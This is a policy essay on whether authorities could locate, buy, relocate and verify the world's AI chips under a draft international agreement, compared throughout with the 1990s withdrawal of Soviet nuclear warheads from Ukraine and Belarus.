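Critics of consolidation doubt that authorities can find enough of the world's AI chips. Supporters think they can, because few companies make the chips and large data centers are hard to hide. Some of the critics' evidence comes from the industry. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told a Senate committee that Nvidia had developed technology to detect smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

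The two sides also disagree about how burdensome compliance would be. Baker expects data center inspections to cost no more than nuclear ones, and Scher and colleagues think most owners could continue operating much as before. Critics expect the greater burden to be lost business and exposed secrets, which an inspection budget does not include.

Another dispute is over how much danger remains after the move. Nobody in Ukraine could use a warhead once it had left for Russia, but a chip moved to a declared data center can still train a forbidden model. Moving chips therefore makes the world safer only if inspectors can notice forbidden training in time and someone can stop it.

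Finally, it is unclear who would hold the chips. Russia already had the staff, the storage sites and a claim to the Soviet arsenal that the other republics came to accept. Supporters believe the present owners can keep their chips under supervision. A critic would reply that these owners have the most to gain from breaking the rules.

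## How many items there are and whether they can be found

Russia took in about 6,000 warheads from its neighbors. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million chips by the end of 2025, which is more than 3,000 for every warhead. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles public data on AI, believes its count of the world's chips is the most complete public one.

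### How Epoch AI counts chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In April, its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's holdings at the end of 2025 at around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's capacity, which implies a total of about 20 million. Sales late in 2025 and revisions presumably explain some of the increase.

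The world had about 20 million chips and about 20 million H100-equivalents. The two numbers match by coincidence, because chips differ in speed. Google's older TPU v5e has about a fifth of an H100's speed, while its newer TPUv7 has 2.3 times an H100's speed.

Chip companies seldom publish exactly how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates many of these numbers from revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware each quarter. Epoch AI uses the company's remarks to investors to divide that revenue among Nvidia's chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For the nine months to October 2025, the revenue was $111 billion, and Epoch AI assumed a price of between $22,000 and $30,000 for an H100 or the closely related H200.

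Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 percent above his figure for the H100's generation and 15 percent below it for Blackwell.

Chip numbers for other companies are harder to estimate. For Google's chips, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Huawei's, it relies on other analysts. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists estimates of Huawei's 2025 output that range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips that China made without foreign parts.

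For most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the upper bound of the 90 percent confidence interval is about twice the lower bound. Corrections can also be large. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the capacity of Google's chips by 36 percent. In March, it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after finding better figures from Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The reduction of 1.1 million chips was about 175 times the number of Soviet warheads outside Russia.

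The database leaves out gaming processors, smaller chip designers and most chips sold before 2022, and it still counts chips that owners have retired. Manufacturers know their own sales exactly, so a government that could demand their records would have a much better count.

### A growing stock

Unlike the stock of Soviet warheads outside Russia, which could only shrink, the stock of AI chips keeps growing. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year since 2022.

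Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI found that the capacity factories add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. It estimates that the total stock still tripled during 2025. In November 2026, its *AI chips* page listed the past year's growth in capacity as 2.6-fold. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have grown to nearly 50 million by late November 2026.

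The table below shows how much the stock would grow, at the older and newer growth rates, over the draft agreement's 120-day deadline and over the 4.9 years between the Soviet breakup and the departure of the last warheads from Belarus. It assumes that the whole stock grows at the rate shown.

| Growth per year | Growth in 120 days | Growth in 4.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 48 percent | About 350-fold |
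| 2.5 times | 35 percent | About 90-fold |

The last column illustrates the rate and is not a forecast. The chips Epoch AI had counted by January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, and 350 times as many would draw 3,500. Chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, but they would still need about 700 gigawatts, not counting cooling. An agreement that banned large training runs would presumably also reduce demand for chips.

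The 120-day column is more useful for judging Article V. Suppose inspectors found all 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start but ignored the factories. At the slower growth rate, companies would have added 7 million more by the deadline, about a quarter of the new total. After a year, 60 percent of the world's capacity would be in chips that inspectors had never registered.

The task therefore has to include monitoring factories, which it never did for the countries giving up Soviet warheads. Chip production is unusually easy to monitor because so few companies are involved. Epoch AI reports that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The main exception is Huawei, which accounted for about 6 percent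 of AI chips in 2025 and uses a separate manufacturing chain, so inspectors would also need access to factories in China.

Controlling new chips would also gradually shrink any hidden stock, because a cheater who could not obtain replacements would lose chips as they wore out. Epoch AI assumes that a chip lasts between three and six years, but even a fairly small cluster could reach the draft's training limit in far less time.

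### Who owns the chips and where they are

The five hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. Despite the large number of chips, authorities could register most of the world's capacity by dealing with these five American companies.

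Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI more recently estimated from customs records that about 10 percent of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. This estimate counts chips by the country they are in, not by who owns them, so the two figures for China need not match.

Among the remaining owners, Epoch AI's *FAQ* mentions dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Together with the Chinese companies, these owners had nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. A search would have to concentrate on them even if every hyperscaler cooperated fully.

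Inspectors who know who bought a chip may also not know which building it is in. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project had mapped 86 sites, which it estimates contain 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Inspectors could therefore reach a large part of the world's capacity with a list of sites no longer than a list of Russia's nuclear sites in the mid-1990s. The other 56 percent is in places Epoch AI has not mapped.

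### Finding clusters of different sizes

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to find chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, public information, electricity use, challenge inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Most of these methods would work better on large clusters than on small ones. The table gives rough estimates of how much electricity a cluster of H100s would use and how soon it could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

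| H100s in the cluster | Power | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 4 months |

The power figures are based on an H100's rated draw of 700 watts, doubled to account for cooling and other equipment. The times assume 8-bit numbers, perfect networking and chips that are busy half the time.

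There is good evidence that outsiders can find sites with 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's map shows 86 sites, which must average at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each if they contain 44 percent of the world's capacity. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, from satellite data and the company's own statements (You et al.). It has also estimated the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. But these owners were not hiding their sites, and some boast about their size. A government that wanted to conceal 100,000 chips might split them up or put them underground, and nobody knows how often a search would succeed.

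Public records also cover many smaller systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, compiled from public information. Owners often disclose their systems, but the dataset is little help in learning about owners who prefer not to. A cluster of 10,000 chips uses about as much power as a large factory, so electricity records might narrow the search for undisclosed clusters without identifying the building.

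A dispute over a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed, suggests that even tens of thousands of chips can be hard to trace. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The reporting implies that some of the others went to China. Nobody has proved this, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them did.

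At around 1,000 chips, sales records probably become more useful than power bills. In one smuggling case, a broker arranged an order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly, but Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted by smugglers.

Most known cases of fewer than 100 chips involve people who talked to reporters, such as a merchant in Shenzhen with 60 chips and a college student with six. Clusters this small would be the hardest to find, and any with more than 16 H100-equivalents would break the rules if their owners did not declare them. They would need between four months and two years to reach the training limit, which would give investigators more time to find them.

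No government has yet run a search like the one in Article V. Authorities would plausibly find nearly all the largest clusters and miss many of the smallest, but this is a judgment based on power use and a few smuggling cases.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Smuggling is the closest thing to a real test of whether chips can be found, because smugglers try to hide them from the American government. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares its own estimate of how many chips have been smuggled with two others. One is by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The other is by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, who projected the CNAS figure for 2024 through 2025. The table gives each estimate in H100-equivalents, with its 90 percent interval in brackets.

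| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates differ more on which chips crossed the border than on how many. For 2024, CNAS estimates 136,000 chips and Epoch AI 169,000, but Epoch AI thinks more of them were H100s or H200s and fewer were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were Blackwells, which are faster still. The other two estimates both draw on the CNAS work, so the three are not independent.

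Epoch AI reached its total in two ways. It first added up public allegations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that. One is Megaspeed's missing chips. In the other, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI then allowed for false allegations and unnoticed smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

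The size of the second adjustment is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling, with a median of 25 percent. It based that median partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent).

The second method was to estimate the Chinese market for smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Neither number is well known, and for 2024 Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This gives a median of about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI gives the first method more weight, but the combined estimate is still close to 700,000 because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them pushes the median up.

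Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the smuggling is substantial. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers those claims unreliable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Smuggling through Malaysia would explain the gap, although countries' trade statistics often differ for more mundane reasons.

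This shows that buyers can get large numbers of chips past American export controls, but it is weaker evidence about how many chips would go undetected under an agreement with China. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise them, and the Chinese government could probably find many of them if it wanted to. Under Article V, it would have to declare them.

The United States would have trouble checking China's declaration. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide. If China declared any number within it, American analysts could not tell from these estimates whether the declaration was complete. They would need inspections and better intelligence, or the sales records of everyone who had handled the chips.

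### What losing 1 percent would mean

One percent of Ukraine's roughly 4,000 warheads would be 40 complete weapons, although anyone who kept one would still need a way to arm and deliver it.

One percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have already taken more than three times that many to China. If someone networked 200,000 perfectly and kept them busy half the time, they could reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 1.4 hours, compared with two years for a cluster of 16.

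A single missing warhead would be an emergency, and nobody proposed letting Ukraine keep a few. A missing H100 would matter much less, because it would have to run for about 32 years to reach the compute limit and would probably break long before then. Chips become dangerous when many are used together, so inspectors can ignore small losses that stay separate, which is why the draft has a threshold.

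A threshold still leaves very little room for error because the stock is so large. Losing one warhead in 4,000 would mean accounting for 99.975 percent of them. The same rate for chips would leave 5,000 H100-equivalents missing, which together could reach the limit in just over two days. If 1 percent of the chips were missing and scattered in 200 clusters of 1,000, each cluster could still reach the limit by itself in 12 days.

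That calculation is too strict because it treats reaching 10²⁴ FLOP as the disaster. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they say, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can already download both. A secret run that just exceeded the limit would break the agreement without necessarily producing anything new.

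Suppose instead that the danger began at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would then need 32 years to reach that level. Only a cluster close to the full 200,000 would be a serious threat, because it could get there in about two months. It would use around 280 megawatts, which would give inspectors a much better chance of finding it.

Whether authorities can find enough chips therefore depends heavily on how much computation is dangerous. If the amount is large, they can concentrate on big sites, where the evidence on detection is encouraging. If it is small, or if better algorithms reduce it, they also have to look for smaller clusters, which may be almost impossible to find. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, the amount would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years.

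### How well outsiders knew the Soviet arsenal

Outsiders also had to estimate the number of Soviet warheads, and they had no official data on tactical weapons. The published totals for Ukraine are nevertheless fairly close. The highest is only around 10 percent above the lowest, while many of Epoch AI's intervals span a factor of two. But a 10 percent difference is still some 400 nuclear weapons. The totals could also be close and still wrong, because they may rely on some of the same sources. An outsider with only these estimates could not have ruled out a few dozen forgotten artillery shells. Even President Kravchuk seems to have lost track of how many tactical weapons were still in Ukraine.

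The withdrawal could go ahead without an outside estimate of the number of warheads because the army collecting them had deployed them and had its own records of where they were. Russia also had strong reason to want them all back. Outside estimates mattered mainly to foreign governments that wanted to know whether the withdrawal was complete.

For chips, the equivalent records are scattered among many companies. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, and a cloud company knows how many it has installed. Between the two, chips may pass through server makers, distributors and brokers in several countries, and as far as is publicly known, nobody has a complete record of where they went.

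## What the items are worth and what else they can do

Everyone in that supply chain paid for the chips and expects to earn the money back, so an agreement has to deal with what the chips are worth as well as how many there are. Ukraine wanted payment for its warheads too, but their only civilian value was in their uranium, which nobody could use until Russia had taken the warheads apart, whereas a chip has civilian value only while it works.

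### What a warhead was worth

Keeping the warheads would have been expensive. Shortly after independence, Ukrainian officials asked officers of the missile forces what a national arsenal would require. According to Pifer, the officers said it would need infrastructure costing billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, and that most of the warheads and missiles would wear out by the end of the 1990s. The government did not mention this review in public, perhaps because disclosing it would have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position.

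The uranium did have a price, because engineers can dilute it into low-enriched uranium for power stations. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tons from dismantled warheads and sell the result to the United States as reactor fuel. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, says this yielded 15,200 tons of reactor-grade uranium, or about 30 tons for each ton of weapons uranium. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, put Russia's total revenue at about $17 billion, according to The Moscow Times (2013). That is about $34 million per ton of weapons uranium, or $1.1 million per ton of the diluted product.

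The United States told Russia that Ukraine should get its share. American officials suggested that Russia cancel some of Ukraine's debt for natural gas, but Russia preferred to pay in reactor fuel. Under the formula that Russian and Ukrainian negotiators worked out, Ukraine would receive the fuel that its warheads could yield, less the cost of making it.

The annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) set the terms of the first exchange. Within ten months, Russia would deliver 100 tons of low-enriched uranium in fuel assemblies (bundles of reactor fuel rods), and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to get started, to be deducted from its later payments to Russia for the uranium.

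At the average price of the American purchase, those 100 tons would have been worth about $112 million, or $560,000 for each of 200 warheads. This estimate is rough because it uses an average price from a sale that lasted 20 years, ignores the cost of making the fuel assemblies, and assumes that the first delivery was meant to match the first 200 warheads. The value per warhead happens to be close to the $500,000 price of 16 H100s, the number at which the draft AI agreement starts to apply. At $560,000 per warhead, the uranium in all 6,250 warheads outside Russia would have been worth about $3.5 billion.

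Ukraine also demanded payment for the tactical warheads, which had gone to Russia in 1992. Ukraine owed Russia between $1.5 billion and $2 billion for gas, and the American diplomat Strobe Talbott argued that Russia might as well cancel part of a debt it was unlikely to collect. Russia agreed, but President Yeltsin made the promise in a private letter because, according to Pifer, the Russian government feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same.

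*Nuclear Developments* (1994), a chronology in the Nonproliferation Review, records an adviser to Belarus's leader saying in January 1994 that the country would seek $500 million from the proceeds of a Russian sale, presumably the uranium deal. At $560,000 each, the 81 warheads on Belarus's missiles would have been worth only about $45 million. The demand looks more reasonable if Belarus was also counting its 725 tactical weapons, which would bring the total to around $450 million.

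Payment in fuel was less useful than it sounds. A Ukrainian state fund was supposed to collect part of the income from electricity generated with the fuel, about $800 million in all, and spend it on a domestic fuel industry. *Ukraine Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, published by the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that the fund would get only a small fraction of this because the Ukrainian currency had lost so much value.

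The warheads were probably worth more to Ukraine in negotiations than as fuel. They brought it the attention of two American presidents, a visit from Bill Clinton, and a promise of help with scrapping the missiles. By the end of the 1990s, Ukraine was one of the largest recipients of American aid. Pifer thinks Washington may even have led Ukraine to demand more by talking to it about little else. Some Ukrainians thought their president, Kravchuk, had still accepted too little in return. In Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*, the opposition leader Ivan Zayetz says Kravchuk "shamefully surrendered to American and Russian pressure."

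The warheads were valuable to Ukraine for bargaining. That value depended on how badly other governments wanted them gone, and Ukraine could use it only once, before the warheads became too old to matter.

### What it would cost to buy the world's chips

At $500,000 for 16, an H100 costs $31,250, slightly above the $22,000 to $30,000 that Epoch AI assumes. If the chip lasts three to six years, it has to earn between 60 cents and $1.20 for every hour of its life to cover that price, before the costs of electricity, buildings and staff.

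Buying all 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would cost $625 billion, at about $31,250 each. At its rate in the nine months to October 2025, Nvidia would take more than four years to earn that much revenue from AI computing.

| Item | Approximate sum |
|---|---|
| US advance to Russia, 1994 | $60 million |
| Ukraine's gas debt to Russia, 1993 | $1.5–2 billion |
| Uranium in the 6,250 warheads outside Russia | $3.5 billion |
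| Russia's revenue from all 500 tons of weapons uranium | $17 billion |
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025, at the H100's price | $625 billion |

Even if adjusting for inflation doubled the older sums, the chips would be worth about 18 times as much as all the uranium Russia sold.

The $625 billion figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it prices all computing capacity as if it came from new H100s. Newer chips usually offer more computing for the money, so their owners paid less per H100-equivalent. Google, which holds about a quarter of the world's capacity, designs many of its own chips and gets them through Broadcom, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's prices for them.

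Older chips have lost some of their value, but the average chip in a stock that triples every year is less than a year old. Spreading each chip's price evenly over a life of three to six years reduces the total by 15 to 30 percent, to between $440 billion and $530 billion.

Other factors would raise the price. The chips are of little use without buildings, power supplies and networks, and an owner forced to sell would claim for lost business too. The stock has also kept growing. If it reached nearly 50 million H100-equivalents by late 2026, as Epoch AI's growth rate implies, the same calculation gives about $1.5 trillion. A standing offer to buy chips at full price would also encourage people to order more from the factories, whereas Ukraine could not have made more warheads to sell.

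No government would need to buy the whole stock, however, because large data centers would keep their chips under Article V. Only the smaller clusters would have to move, and nobody has measured how much capacity they hold. If they hold 1 percent of the total, buying them all would cost about $6 billion, which is much closer to the sums of the 1990s.

### Losing a chip, moving it, or losing some of its uses

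An owner who loses a chip also loses all the income it would have earned. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would avoid most of this loss by leaving chips in private ownership and letting them run existing AI services, such as the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement takes effect.

Moving a chip costs much less than losing it. A cluster of 1,000 H100s costs about $31 million, so each idle month wastes roughly $430,000 to $870,000 of that. Shipping and rent would add to the expense. Finding space may be harder, since Scher and colleagues expect some receiving data centers would have to expand first. They also want AI chips kept apart from most other computers so that the chips are easier to monitor, but they concede that this might cause more inconvenience than it saves, and they do not insist on it.

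The largest cost to the big AI companies would be that they could no longer train new models, or retrain old ones, beyond the draft's limits. The draft allows exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. It would also let the Executive Council cap the number of chips made each year, which would hurt Nvidia more than its customers. A cap might protect the value of existing chips, since fewer new ones would replace them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but do not estimate those costs.

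The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that growers had to hand over to the government. If the government seized AI chips, it would almost certainly have to pay for them too.

An owner who keeps the chips but may no longer train large models has a weaker claim to compensation. Since *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts have usually judged restrictions on use by weighing the size of the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. A company that bought 100,000 chips to train new models could argue that it had lost most of what it paid for. The government would answer that the chips can still earn money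 by running existing models, and that it was protecting the public. An order to move chips into someone else's building falls between seizure and regulation, and a court might rule for either side.

Inspections raise a separate legal problem because forcing data centers to admit inspectors could count as taking property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farms' property by making them admit union organizers. But it said the government may generally require reasonable safety inspections as a condition of a license. Congress could try to bring data center inspections under this exception by licensing large clusters.

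Constant inspection has precedents in two US industries, though neither has to admit inspectors from China. Scher and colleagues point out that two federal inspectors are stationed at every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, and that slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector on site.

### Why location settles so little

Once a warhead was in a Russian depot, a guard could see that nobody was using it. Russia could also dilute the warhead's uranium. The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* describes diluted uranium as fit only for peaceful purposes, and turning it back into weapons material would take an enrichment plant.

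A chip in a declared data center goes on working, so inspectors who know where it is still have to find out what it is doing. They would need to tell apart:

- AI work and other computing, such as weather forecasting or military calculations.
- Running a finished model and training one.
- Training runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval, from larger ones that need approval or are banned.
- A small job that stands alone and a small part of a large job spread over several sites.

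Scher and colleagues list several methods that inspectors could combine. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure a building's power use, heat and network traffic. Owners would declare what each chip had been doing, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether they got the same result.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how such checks could be combined into an audit. The owner keeps a record of how it used every chip. Inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, then ask whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

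An H100 working in 8-bit numbers and busy half the time would take about 280,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. To show how strict the audit would have to be, the table gives those hours as a share of a site's yearly chip-hours, alongside the share for a limit a thousand times higher.

| H100s at the site | Share needed for 10²⁴ FLOP | Share needed for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 percent | Impossible in a year |
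| 10,000 | 0.32 percent | Impossible in a year |
| 100,000 | 0.032 percent | 32 percent |

At a site with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to verify more than 99.96 percent of the year's work to rule out a single forbidden run by this method alone. The biggest sites are the hardest to audit, even though they are the easiest to find. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could leave almost a third of the work unverified, so the choice of limit matters as much for monitoring chips as for finding them.

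Re-running jobs also requires a data center that both sides trust not to leak the owner's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also do not expect power readings alone to reveal what chips are doing if a determined government is trying to disguise it.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model's parameters. A chip running a finished model mostly sends out text, which takes little capacity. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly within the group, but give each group only a slow link to the rest of the building. The groups could still answer users' questions, but they could not work together efficiently on a large training run.

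This is the closest chip equivalent of dilution, but it is easier to undo because an owner could restore the fast connections with new cables. It is also better at stopping very large runs than at enforcing the draft's low limit. A group of 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations by itself in about three months, but would need 250 years to reach 10²⁷.

### What inspectors could do now

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that governments could not yet verify rules about the computations in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. The assessment is deliberately cautious and assumes that developers will learn to train large models across many sites, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that the rules must also cover.

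One of their schemes requires two things that do not exist yet: hardware in data centers that records what the chips are doing, and a second data center that rival governments would set up and both check. The second data center would analyze the records and report only whether the owner had kept to the rules.

Scher and Thiergart likewise conclude that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research. One promising design would add a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the owner's declaration. In late 2024 they thought engineers could develop and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

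According to both reports, international agreements are still feasible, partly because people can make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data center, count the chips and check the cables do not need chips with built-in monitoring. Aaron Scher helped write both reports and the draft agreement, so their similar conclusions are not independent.

The draft also requires owners to switch off any chip if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing. Owners would keep their idle chips but earn nothing from them, so the cost that Article V was meant to avoid would return. Switching off the entire 2025 stock for a year would waste between $100 billion and $200 billion of its purchase price. Governments therefore have a financial reason to develop ways to check what chips are doing before they sign an agreement.

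### How better algorithms weaken the limit

A limit on operations is an indirect way to limit what a model can do, which is what governments care about. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before a model is trained.

The substitute gets worse as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the rate they cite, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. The draft would not require approval for a run of that size, which 16 H100s could complete in about three days. Harack and colleagues also allow five years for making the rules verifiable. Without limits on research, the limit on training could restrict little by the time inspectors can enforce it well.

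Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump like that would leave governments little time to respond.

To guard against more efficient training methods, the draft bans research into them, allows the Technical Body to lower the limits, and restricts training runs above 10²² FLOP to approved techniques. Inspectors would read the code before such a run began, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. Smaller runs would escape this check, and a much better algorithm would do the most damage there. The 1990s agreements did not face this problem with uranium, because the amount needed for a bomb was not falling by a third each year.

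Running existing models could become dangerous too, if they were good enough to do AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously have this ability, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models have improved a good deal since then, and that judgment may no longer hold. If it doesn't, inspectors would have to know what a model was being asked to do, which is far more intrusive than checking that nobody is training it.

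### Whether pooling chips makes them more dangerous

Chips can do more when they are connected, whereas a warhead did not become more powerful when Russia stored it next to others. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 32 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, but 200 such clusters connected in one building could do it in about two months. A plan meant to reduce the danger might therefore give the host country a more powerful computing system than it had before.

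However, chips in the same building are not necessarily connected, and inspectors could insist on slow links between the clusters. Pooling would also change little for the countries with the most chips. Most US capacity is probably in large data centers already, so the small clusters would add only slightly to what the biggest US companies can do. Leaving chips scattered may not be much safer. If developers learn to train efficiently across many sites, as Harack and colleagues assume they will, a government could use its small clusters together without moving them.

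The objection is stronger for a country with many small clusters and no large data center. Consolidation would give that country an ability it lacked, and the government could expel the inspectors and replace the cables. Several medium-sized sites would be safer than one large one, though they would need more inspectors.

Scher and colleagues would rely on other countries to disable the chips, which is easier when the chips are all in one known place. The Executive Council might eventually be able to switch them off remotely. Until then, another country would have to attack the building or cut off its power, and the host would have to believe that other countries were willing to do so.

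## Who could hold the chips, and who controls them now

Anyone consolidating AI chips has to decide who will hold them and who will control their use. In 1991, the Soviet armed forces both held and controlled the nuclear warheads, with their own guards, storage sites, technicians and launch codes. Several companies and governments share those roles for AI chips, and they often want different things.

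### Who controlled the warheads in Ukraine

A warhead on a country's soil is of little military use to that country unless its troops guard the warhead, its technicians can service it and its leaders can order a launch. Between the end of 1991 and 1994, Ukraine had some of these powers and Moscow had the rest.

| Element of control | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Territory | Ukraine |
| Physical custody | Former Soviet units, many of which swore loyalty to Ukraine in mid-1993 |
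| Pay, housing and supplies for the troops | Ukraine |
| Launch codes | Moscow |
| Warhead maintenance | Russia's defense ministry and Russian plants |
| Legal ownership | Disputed |

The 12th Main Directorate, a branch of the Soviet and later the Russian defense ministry, shared responsibility for warheads with the missile and bomber crews. It ran the central stores, set the rules for handling warheads, and organized their transport and servicing. Russia therefore inherited an office that knew where the warheads were and how to move them. The first train of tactical warheads left Ukraine on 14 February 1992, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Ukraine’s leadership should have fought to keep its tactical nuclear weapons*.

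The launch codes stayed in Moscow. Under the Minsk agreement of December 1991, the Russian president needed the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to use the strategic weapons. Ukraine's president therefore had a right to object to a launch, but no known way to physically stop one.

Ukraine at first said it wanted operational control of the weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russian officers replied that any interference with their command systems would be a direct military threat to Russia. In practice, Ukraine had what it called administrative control, which meant it paid, housed and supplied the troops.

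Harvard's Belfer Center notes that many missile units in Ukraine, including some with physical custody of warheads, took Ukrainian military oaths in mid-1993. Bomber crews and the units that handled their weapons had also joined the Ukrainian forces. General Yevgeny Maslin, who headed the 12th Main Directorate, reportedly said that year that Russia had in effect lost control of the nuclear weapons in Ukraine, although Moscow could still prevent the missiles from being fired. Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain full control range from a few months to a year and a half.

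To keep the warheads working, Ukraine would have had to replace parts that decay within years, and only Russian plants made those parts. Ukraine could not make or service warheads, although it did have uranium mines, research reactors and the factory that had built the SS-18 and SS-24 missiles. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, calls these assets "a generous starter package".

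The troops' change of loyalty also disrupted maintenance. Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, reports that the rules on who could access the warheads grew vaguer once the troops were under Ukrainian control. This account warrants some caution, because Russian officials had an interest in making Ukraine look like an unsafe place to keep the warheads.

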